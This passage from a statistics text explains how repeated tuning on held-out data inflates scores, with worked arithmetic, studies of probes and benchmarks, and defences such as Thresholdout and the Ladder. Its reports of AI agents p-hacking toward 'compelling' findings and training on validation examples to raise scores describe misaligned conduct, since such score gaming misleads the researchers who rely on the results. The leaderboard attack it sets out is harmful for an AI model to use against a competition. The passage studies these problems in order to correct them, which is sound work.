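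Researchers can test part of what a viewer claims to see. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes the lineup protocol, in which a viewer sees the real plot hidden among others made from data without the pattern. For the faces and houses, the analyst could shuffle the picture labels 19 times, draw the two average curves each time, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the real plot to pick the odd one out of the 20. If faces and houses don't really differ, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so this is a test at the 5% level.

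Software can also compare the plots. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a model that rates how far each plot departs from what noise would produce, and *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) presents a package that makes such comparisons repeatable. But a lineup tests only whether a pattern exists, and choosing the window where the gap is widest exaggerates the difference even when it is real.

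To measure how far a choice followed the noise, someone would have to make the choice again on other data. A person can't do this properly, because she remembers the first plot. An AI agent can, since its operator can reset it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use this to correct the p-values of agents that choose their own statistical analysis:

1. The agent analyses the data and reports one analysis, with its p-value and code.
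2. The researchers run that code on many random subsamples of the data. They separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the original from the rest.
3. They reset the agent, give it the original instructions and one subsample at a time, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.
4. They divide the rate at which it does so on the favourable subsamples by its overall rate, and multiply the original p-value by the answer.

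If the agent picks the same analysis whatever the results, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when it looks favourable, the multiplier is 2, so a p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.08.

On simulated data with no effects, four leading agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time when the researchers asked for a compelling finding. The correction brought these rates close to 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data about the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis each time. An analyst's account of how they chose an analysis is therefore weak evidence, at least when the analyst is an AI agent.

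The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that its behaviour stabilises as the dataset grows. It corrects p-values rather than held-out scores, but the principle applies to both. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses Russo and Zou's measure for AI-assisted analysis in general, including repeated inspection of the same validation data. An agent's written output can also provide a cruder limit, since a choice that takes k bits to describe can carry at most k bits of information about the noise.

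A research group can try a rough version of the replay with people. Several colleagues each get a plot of a different random half of the data and choose a window independently. If they choose nearly the same window, the choice probably depends little on noise. If their windows vary widely, chance probably had a large influence on the original analyst's choice, and she should score the model on data she has not plotted.

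## Choosing hyperparameters by trial and error on the test data

An analyst who tunes hyperparameters on the test data chooses them entirely by their test scores, so simple arithmetic gives a good idea of how much the chosen setting's score is inflated.

### The best of 40 equally good settings

Suppose an analyst tries 40 hyperparameter settings, and each produces a model that would classify 70% of new cases correctly. She scores all 40 models on the same 200 test cases. Each model gets 140 cases right on average, but the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5 cases. The standard error of each accuracy is therefore 3.2 percentage points.

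Each setting has about a 7% chance of scoring 75% or more. If the 40 scores were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 75% would be 1 − 0.93⁴⁰, or about 94%. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so her best score would average about 77%. Each score is an unbiased estimate, but the highest would average about 7 points too high.

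The same calculation for other numbers of settings and test cases gives these average inflations:

| Settings tried | Standard errors above the truth | Inflation, 200 cases | Inflation, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |

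Most of the inflation comes from the first few settings tried. With 200 test cases, going from 40 settings to 1,000 adds only 3.5 points. Using ten times as many test cases cuts the inflation by about two thirds.

Real settings are rarely independent, which lowers these figures. Two independent settings with 70% accuracy would differ on 84 of the 200 cases, one right and the other wrong, but neighbouring settings of the same program differ on far fewer. If every pair differed on only 21 cases, their scores would have a correlation of 0.75, which by Biau's rule halves the inflation to 3.5 points.

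Real settings also differ in quality. Suppose the true accuracies of the 40 settings vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winning setting will then score about 78% and have a true accuracy of about 72%. Tuning improves true accuracy by about 2 points, but the reported score is about 6 points too high.

The best of 40 cross-validated scores is inflated in the same way, because each average still carries the luck of the same 200 cases.

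### Forty classifiers on shuffled brain recordings

Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, tested this on real EEG noise. They used recordings of 24 volunteers who had watched rapid streams of letters and reported the one or two digits hidden among them. The classifier had to tell from the EEG whether a trial contained one digit or two. The researchers shuffled these labels within each person, so any AUC reliably above 0.5 had to be spurious. They then did the following:

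1. Split the volunteers at random into 12 for tuning and 12 for a lock box, which played no part in the choice.
2. Set up 40 classifiers, from four types at ten strengths of regularisation (a penalty that stops a classifier from fitting its training data too closely).
3. Train each classifier at one moment of the recording and test it at every other moment, using five-fold cross-validation on the tuning half. Repeat for every training moment and average the AUC over all the pairs.
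4. Keep the classifier with the highest average and run it on the lock box.
5. Repeat all of this 1,000 times with new shuffles and new splits.

The winning classifier had an average AUC of 0.516 on the tuning half and 0.500 on the lock box. A classifier picked at random scored about the same on the lock box, so the winner's extra 0.016 on the tuning half was entirely inflation.

The inflation is small because each score is an average over many pairs of moments and 12 people, so there is little noise to exploit. The lock box scores had a standard deviation of about 0.014 across repetitions. The inflation was therefore about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly what picking the best of five independent classifiers would give, because the 40 classifiers overlapped so much that they were equivalent to about five independent ones.

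Although the average was 0.516, one of the 1,000 repetitions produced a publishable result. The winner's AUC stayed well above 0.5 for a long stretch after the first digit had appeared, and the stretch was significant on a standard test. Researchers often take such a pattern as a sign that the brain is holding something in working memory. The same classifier had no significant result on the lock box. Hosseini and colleagues picked this repetition by hand, so it shows what a researcher could find and write up, but not how often that would happen.

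The two linear types of classifier won 679 of the 1,000 contests, although they were no better than the others on shuffled data. They also came last about twice as often as the more complex types, because their scores varied more. Choosing the highest score therefore favours settings whose scores vary more.

### A search that runs for 400 generations

Researchers usually run more than one round of comparison. In a second simulation on the same recordings, again with shuffled labels, Hosseini and colleagues used a program that improved its settings step by step. They reduced each trial to 64 numbers, which measured the strength of different frequencies in the quarter of a second after the first digit. The program changed only 64 weights, which multiplied these numbers before they went to the classifier, always the same support vector machine.

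The program began with ten sets of weights, all close to 1. It scored each set by its average AUC over ten random splits of the tuning trials, training on 85% of them and testing on the rest each time. It kept the best set, made ten slightly altered copies, scored those, and continued for 400 generations, for a total of 4,000 sets. The researchers set aside a further 15% of the trials as a lock box. They recorded its scores after every generation but did not use them in the search.

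They ran the search 16 times. Over the generations, the AUC rose on the tuning trials but not on the lock box. At the end, the tuning score was significantly above chance in all 16 runs. The lock box score was significant in one, which is about what a 5% threshold produces from noise.

The information leaked through the weights, because each generation kept those that suited the chance patterns in the tuning trials. The classifier itself never trained on the trials it was about to be tested on.

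The researchers tested significance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times, retraining the classifier each time, and checking how often the shuffled AUC beat the real one. But they kept the final weights throughout, so the test compared a score that 400 generations of search had raised with scores that no search had raised. Noise came out as significant 16 times out of 16. A valid test would repeat the whole search on every shuffled dataset. Anyone who uses a shuffling test as evidence that a tuned score is real should say whether the tuning was repeated on each shuffle.

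Hosseini and colleagues also informally surveyed neuroscience papers that used classifiers, and rarely found a documented precaution against this kind of tuning.

### Overfitting the score that guides the search

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave a general account of the problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. According to Roth's summary, searching over a grid of settings systematically overfits the selection criterion, the score used to compare the settings.

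A search that adjusts hyperparameters to raise the held-out score in effect uses the held-out examples as a second training set. With enough freedom, it overfits them by fitting their random quirks. The EEG search, with its 64 weights, is an extreme case, but a grid of 40 settings has the same problem to a lesser degree.

As a result, the winning score is too high, and the winning setting may not be the best one. Suppose 39 of the 40 settings have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 72%. With independent scores on 200 cases, the better setting scores highest only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the analyst picks one of the less accurate settings, with a test score of about 77%. With 2,000 cases, she picks the better setting a little over 40% of the time.

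Noise in the criterion therefore matters as much as its bias. If a criterion scores every setting two points too low, the search still finds the best one, but if it is correct on average and very noisy, the search will often pick the wrong one. This is a reason to compare settings by repeated cross-validation rather than on one small validation set, even when a separate test set will provide the final score.

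The same bias distorts comparisons between methods. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings of a new method on 200 test cases and runs an older method once, with its default settings. If both methods are equally good and the 100 scores are independent, the new method's best score will be about 8 points higher. Even if the scores are so correlated that the gap shrinks to 3 points, many papers have claimed progress based on smaller gaps. Varma and Simon (2006) found a similar bias in cross-validated error rates, so they recommended nested cross-validation.

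### Measurements on 2,047 datasets

EEG recordings with shuffled labels show what tuning can produce from nothing. To find out what it does to ordinary tables of data with real signal, Roth compared several kinds of tuning on the test data with a clean analysis of the same datasets:

| What the analyst does | Average change in AUC | Datasets where the AUC rose |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 10 settings by test score | +0.040 | 92% |
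| Reports the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 | 92% |
| Uses the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | 76% |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In a random forest, for example, it determines which examples each tree receives. Analysts often stop training early when a model trains in rounds, since too many rounds lead to overfitting. They watch a held-out score and stop when it no longer improves, which is harmless unless they report that same score.

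Only part of the +0.040 gain is inflation. The pool had 19 settings, with nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five single decision trees. The clean comparison used one of them picked at random, which will sometimes be a single tree on a problem that suits a forest. Choosing by test score avoids many of those poor picks, and that part of the gain would carry over to new data. A better baseline would choose among the same ten settings by cross-validation on the training data and then score the winner on the test set.

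When the analyst "chose" from a single random setting, the average difference should have been zero because there was nothing to select, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to noise or to the greater stability of the clean score, but noise wouldn't move an average over 2,047 datasets that far. The two sides evidently differ in some way besides the selection. Measured from the result for one setting, the gain from choosing among ten would be 0.061, not 0.040.

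**Picking a seed.** Different seeds for the same model should be equally good on average, so the entire gain from reporting the best of them is inflation. In a second experiment on 1,965 datasets, picking the best of ten seeds raised the AUC of random forests by 0.016 but did not change that of logistic regression, whose training involved no randomness. For random forests, the inflation grew from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with 100. Calculating the expected best of several random scores reproduces all five of Roth's measurements to three decimal places if the AUC varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.0105.

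That makes the first figure of +0.045 hard to explain. In that experiment the seed presumably changed more than the model's training, such as how the data were split. For someone who only reruns training with a new seed, 0.016 is the better guide.

**Sample size.** Roth also drew samples of different sizes from the larger datasets. The first four rows below use 239 datasets with at least 2,000 examples each, and the last two use 152 with at least 10,000.

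| Examples | Picking a setting | Best of 10 seeds | Rescaling on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.005 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 | +0.002 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | 0.000 |

With 50 examples, tuning on the test data adds more than 0.1 to the AUC, enough to make a useless model look promising. With 10,000, the gain from picking a seed almost disappears, while the gain from picking a setting levels off at about 0.04. Roth attributes this remaining gain to real differences in how well models perform on a given dataset, which more data doesn't remove. He estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain from picking a setting at around 2,000 examples and about 10% at 10,000.

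The second estimate is more convincing than the first, but both treat the gain from picking a seed as a direct measure of noise. Replacing 0.045 with the 0.016 from the other experiment would bring the share at the typical dataset size well below half. The steep fall between 2,000 and 5,000 examples is also suspicious. If noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, the seed figure would have fallen from 0.059 to about 0.037, not to 0.007. The set of datasets changes between those two sizes, so the table can't show at what size the inflation becomes negligible.

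For early stopping, the only evidence on dataset size is a comparison across datasets, in which the inflation was barely related to size (a rank correlation of −0.08). The inflation was small, probably because a model changes little between 70 and 80 rounds of training, so the analyst is choosing among nearly identical models.

### Choosing a layer for a probe

The same problem arises in research on the inner workings of language models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether the model's answer is deceptive. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, so a model with 80 layers yields 80 probes, and the choice of layer is a hyperparameter.

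No single layer is best for every probe, so researchers can't avoid the choice by agreeing on one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports the AUC of probes for biased text at every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On the harder of two versions of the task, the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC. The best layer differed between the models and between kinds of bias, and in five of eight cases it was one of the first two. If the same scores were used to pick the best layer and to measure its advantage, some of that advantage is inflation.

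In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the training data to choose which layer of a 32-layer model to probe for deception, high-stakes situations and flattery of the user. For each behaviour, they ran five-fold cross-validation, keeping matched pairs of examples in the same fold, and chose the layer with the highest AUC, taking the earliest if there was a tie. They then tested probes from that layer on separate datasets. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), whose data on high-stakes conversations Bajwa and Poesio reused, had also chosen the layer on training data.

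For the deception probes, the cross-validated AUC used to choose the layer was 1.000 at the chosen layer and at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. On two new datasets combined, the best probe reached 0.722. Most of that drop comes from the change of data, not the choice of layer, since ten layers in a row were almost equally good. Still, a paper that reported only the cross-validated score would have given a very poor estimate of how the probe performs on other data.

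The best layer for the training data may not be the best for other data, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with one simple kind of probe, then used that layer for all the other kinds. Both can make the final scores lower than they might have been, but neither can inflate them.

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) chose its settings on data kept separate from the final measurements. It divided 108 scenarios for testing language models into four parts: 35 to train the probes, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose another setting, and 40 for the final measurements. It kept related requests, with all their translations and repeated responses, in the same part, so that a near-copy of a scenario used in the final measurements couldn't influence the choices.

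Sixteen scenarios make a very small validation set, which limits how well this approach can work. For one of the models, just two responses in that set showed the behaviour, and both came from the same group of related requests, so the choice of layer for that model was close to arbitrary. That could make the results worse, but it doesn't bias the final measurements, which come from the other 40 scenarios.

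Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, asked whether a model internally distinguishes a test from real use. They trained 480 probes, one for each of six training datasets at each of 80 layers. For each training dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUC on one benchmark and reported its AUC on that same benchmark. The two best probes, from layers 24 and 23, had AUCs of 0.829 and 0.816. Each is the highest of 80 scores, so both are probably somewhat too high.

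The inflation is unlikely to explain the result. The four best probes all came from layers 23 and 24, although they were trained on different data. This is only weak evidence, since all four were scored on the same benchmark questions and chance could have favored the same layers each time. The researchers compared the probe that scored 0.816 with random probes at its layer, which had an AUC of 0.517. A fairer comparison would have picked the best random probe from all 80 layers. That probe would have scored above 0.517, but probably not 0.3 higher. The researchers also used the benchmark to set the cutoff for classifying a prompt as a test, so only their results on other datasets are unaffected by the choice of layer and cutoff.

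Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates accuracy. They trained probes on 16 models to predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. Each of their 11 tasks had about 800 examples, and they probed 12 layers per model with three-fold cross-validation, never putting the same word in two folds. They compared the highest cross-validated accuracy over the 12 layers with the accuracy they got by choosing the layer for each fold based on the other two folds. The first method gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

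This is the result we would expect from overlapping settings. With 800 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the best of 12 independent layers would score about 2.3 points too high. The inflation is smaller here because neighbouring layers have similar activations and some layers are clearly worse than others. The true inflation may be slightly larger than measured, because the scores used to choose the layer for each fold came from probes trained partly on that fold. Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to restate their earlier results if the gap exceeded 0.03 and grew with model depth, but it did neither.

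With several hundred examples or more, picking the best layer on the test data usually adds a point or two at most. With 50 examples it could add much more. A paper can help readers judge the effect by reporting the scores at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.63 at the first layer, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Since any layer from 36 to 76 would have given nearly the same result, picking the best one can't have inflated the score by much. A high score at a single layer, with mediocre scores at the layers on either side, would be a warning sign of inflation.

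Layer choice matters more when a probe has to work on a different kind of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical facts in textbook language and tests them on the same kind of facts in other styles. The main results use the layer with the highest held-out AUC for each model and style. With layers chosen this way, the AUC fell by an average of 0.095 when the style changed. When the layer was chosen using only textbook validation data, the drop was 0.160.

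The difference of 0.065 is much larger than anything Acharya and colleagues found, but not all of it is inflation. Different layers may be better for different styles, and someone with labelled examples in each style could choose a layer for each. A hospital that has only textbook examples when it sets up the probe can't do this, and should expect the larger drop.

A high probe accuracy may not be the best of many layers, even when researchers trained probes at every layer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 97.8% for probes that detect prompts encouraging biased reasoning. The researchers ran probes at all 80 layers of two models, which makes a best-layer figure plausible. But the 97.8% is an average over four families of bias, with accuracies from 93.9% to 99.8%, and training probes at every layer doesn't by itself mean that each of the four accuracies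 comes from the best layer. Readers should check how the researchers chose the layer, and on which data, before discounting such a number.

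## Using the same held-out data many times

An analyst who scores 40 settings and keeps the best compares them all in one round, but most projects take many rounds. She uses the winning score to decide what to change, scores the new version on the same held-out data, and repeats this for weeks. This gradually makes her model depend on the held-out examples, although it never trains on them. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. The 400-generation search on shuffled brain recordings was an automated case.

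A whole research field can reuse the same held-out data through a benchmark, a public dataset with a standard test set. Researchers see which methods scored well, build on them, and score their own versions on the same test set. After ten years, the surviving methods are the ones that did well on those particular examples, so the test set has in effect become training data.

### A good score from random guesses

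Adaptive reuse can inflate a score much more than picking the best of many attempts does. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on competitions like those hosted by the company Kaggle. Competitors submit answers for unlabeled test examples. Kaggle scores each submission on some of the hidden labels, shows the result on a public leaderboard, and keeps the other labels for the final ranking.

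Suppose there are 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which the public leaderboard uses 4,000. The attacker has no model and does the following:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and note each score.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

Each remaining list beats chance by about 0.6 percentage points on average on the 4,000 scored labels, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the final entry should score about 61% on the leaderboard, while the best single list would score about 52.6%. After 4,000 lists, the final entry should score about 71%. On the other 8,000 labels, it will still be right half the time.

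An ordinary analysis can inflate a held-out score without anyone intending it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 examples, half for training and half held out, and 10,000 features of pure noise. She looks for features that correlate with the label in the training half and, as a precaution, keeps only those whose correlation has the same sign in the held-out half. She then builds a classifier in which the 500 strongest features vote. It scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%. The precaution inflated the held-out score because it kept only features that happened to match the held-out labels.

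### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put the held-out data behind a program, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything she likes with the training data, but she can only reach the held-out data by asking the program about a model:

1. The program computes the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the model is not badly overfitted.
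3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out the exact held-out score by finding the point where the answer changes. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout to check her noise features, her classifier no longer overfitted the held-out half. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 features carried real information, and she still found a good classifier.

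In theory, the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. But by the theorem's formula, an analyst needs about 55 million held-out examples to get 100 answers that are all within five points of the truth with 95% probability, with a budget of ten overfitted models. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulations and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

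### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs to reveal even less, because it only has to show each team's best result. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm compares each submission's score with the team's previous best. The leaderboard shows the new score if it is better by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old one.

Under the random-guess attack, an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's score was about as far off as the best of the same number of random lists would be. Each random list that sets a record makes the next record harder to reach, so the attacker collects only a handful of useful lists. Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The ranking hardly changed, but that competition had shown little overfitting.

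Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that reveals one bit per submission. The searcher in their study is an AI agent that writes and runs its own training code:

1. The researchers fix two limits in advance, here 50 submissions and seven improvements.
2. The agent trains a model on the training data and submits it.
3. A program scores the model on the validation set and compares the score with the best so far, without showing either number.
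4. The program replies "improved" or "not improved". After an improvement, the new model becomes the one to beat.
5. The agent decides what to try next, and the search ends when it reaches either limit.

The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with.

The error bound comes from counting the models that such a search could produce. If the training set and random choices are fixed, the agent's behaviour depends only on the replies it receives, so each sequence of replies leads to one model. The six improvements after the first submission can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in 13,983,816 ways. The seventh model to set a record is therefore one of about 14 million that someone could in principle have listed before seeing the validation data.

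For any single model on that list, the chance that its validation accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation cases. Adding this chance over N possible models gives a margin of

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Bertran and colleagues allow 5% in total, divided equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model (N = 1) and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. Going from one candidate to 14 million only doubles the margin, because N enters through its logarithm. The same formula gives these margins for other validation sets:

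| Validation cases | Margin for the first model | Margin for the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.8 points | 33.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

These are worst-case limits. A more exact calculation gives narrower ones for models with accuracy far from 50%, such as 2.5 points below and 2.0 above for a model that scored 94% on 5,000 images. The guarantee fails if someone picks the two limits after seeing how the search went.

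### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Hardly any benchmarks have had such protection. Researchers have compared thousands of models on the same few test sets, which in theory could cause severe overfitting. They can check whether this happened by collecting a new test set and scoring the old models on it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image source and the instructions to labellers, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was lower than on the original test sets, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

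A fall of this size looks like the result of ten years of tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues concluded otherwise. They split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts:

- the **adaptivity gap**, which is the inflation from fitting models to the old test images;
- the **distribution gap**, which arises if the new images are harder or easier than the old ones;
- the **generalization gap**, which is the sampling error of the new test set, here about one point at most.

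Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones on the new test sets. If the adaptivity gap were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost more, because researchers had more opportunity to adapt them to the old test set. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models barely changed on either benchmark. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images. They therefore attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, had also found no overfitting from tuning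 on the test set.

The evidence against large overfitting is stronger than the evidence against small overfitting. The old ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score is about 0.2 percentage points, and picking the best of 1,000 independent, equally good models would inflate the chosen model's score by about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues couldn't detect an inflation that small with their comparison.

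Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test because the labels for the public leaderboard and the final ranking come from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder without knowing it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between competing models. These models tend to get the same examples right, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that having many possible labels also helps, because it makes attacks on the test set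 harder.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that a successful training strategy is usually simple to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but end up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If a competent colleague could rebuild the model from that list without seeing the validation set, the model can't depend much on the quirks of the validation examples.

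Their experiment has three roles, all played by copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model. An "explorer" tries to improve a model, sometimes over several hundred rounds, and receives a validation score after each round. A "compressor" reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A "reproducer" receives only this description and the training data and builds the model from scratch. The researchers also kept back a holdout set that no agent could see.

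The eight tasks covered a wide range:

| Task | Validation cases |
|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 |
| Classifying artificial gene-activity data | 20,000 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 20,000 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet images | 25,000 |
| Training a model to generate images | 5,000 |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | 5,000 |
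| Training a small language model | 5 million tokens |

The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. The researchers used the compressor to shorten the strategy behind each of 41 improvements. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in all but three cases, which were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On six tasks the researchers also gave the reproducer an empty description, and it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains depended on the short descriptions. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, and performance fell sharply at eight.

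They then repeated the searches with the one-bit Ladder. The explorer did as well as before on the holdout data, or slightly better, on every task, so the exact scores had evidently not helped it much.

The compression result is weaker evidence that inflation is small than it seems. The 5% criterion is relative, so a reproducer can score 4.7 points below an explorer that scored 94% and still pass. The mathematical guarantee is also very loose. For a 32-token description, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, the margin is about 20 points, and it applies to the reproducer's model rather than the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and treat the number of tokens as a practical measure. The holdout scores are stronger evidence. In the Ladder runs on the five classification tasks, they differed from the validation scores by at most 1.9 points.

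They also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise the validation score, and they gave it the validation examples and their labels. They shrank the validation set for several tasks, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and made some of the labels wrong for two of those tasks. Validation results were more than 10% better than holdout results at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

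In these runs the agents overfitted by training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, and others finished by training on them alone. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions can expose this kind of cheating. It provides little evidence about whether an agent that sees only scores would overfit if told to maximise them, because the researchers changed the instructions and the access to the data at the same time.

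### Thirty-four methods and six models

An agent that sees only scores can overfit badly. Full benchmarks for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard take a long time to run. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the whole benchmark.

Researchers gave a coding agent the results of six AI models on 107 tasks and asked it to invent a method for choosing 32 of the tasks and using them to predict a model's score on all 107. They judged each method by cross-validation, leaving out one of the six models at a time. The agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers also tested every version on a seventh model whose results the agent never received.

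Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Someone who saw only the validation error would have concluded that the problem was solved, but the search had not reduced the error on new models.

Cross-validation did not prevent this. Each method predicted models that it had not used, but the coding agent had already seen how earlier methods did on those same six models. The agent could also choose from more than 10²⁷ possible sets of 32 tasks out of 107, and it could change the prediction formula. The result for new models comes from a single model, so the true average error could be well above or below 4 points, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.01.

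### Agents that compete on Kaggle

AI agents that enter Kaggle competitions fall between these two cases. They write many candidate solutions, score them on validation data, and submit the one with the best score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues, which found that agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final submission by test score instead of validation score. Part of that gain is inflation from choosing by test score. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites the same study on how a gap between validation and test results can misdirect the search.

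Earlier researchers had also found that agents got worse if they searched for too long, and had attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the explanation on 30 competitions. In the older procedure, each agent splits the data as it likes and reports its own validation score. They replaced this with a fixed procedure:

1. Before the search, divide the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission.
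2. Hide the labels of both 10% portions from the agents.
3. Score every solution in a separate program, on the same examples each time.
4. When the search ends, choose the solution with the best score on the last 10%.

They measured success by percentile rank, the agent's position among the human competitors. With the older procedure, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed one, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

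Hambardzumyan and colleagues got similar results whether they chose the final solution by its score on the portion that had guided the search or on the untouched portion. If the agents had been overfitting the first portion, choosing by the second should have given better results. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, had caused the earlier decline. They add that agents may still overfit when they get more computing power.

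Noisy evaluation also inflates scores. When each agent makes its own split, some solutions get easier examples than others, and the search favours them even if they memorised nothing. With fixed splits, every solution faces the same examples, so an easy set raises all the scores together and hardly affects which solution wins. Bugs also inflated scores, and in some runs a faulty scoring program produced a perfect validation score that misled the rest of the search. The new procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels and took over the scoring together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

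### What determines how fast held-out data wear out

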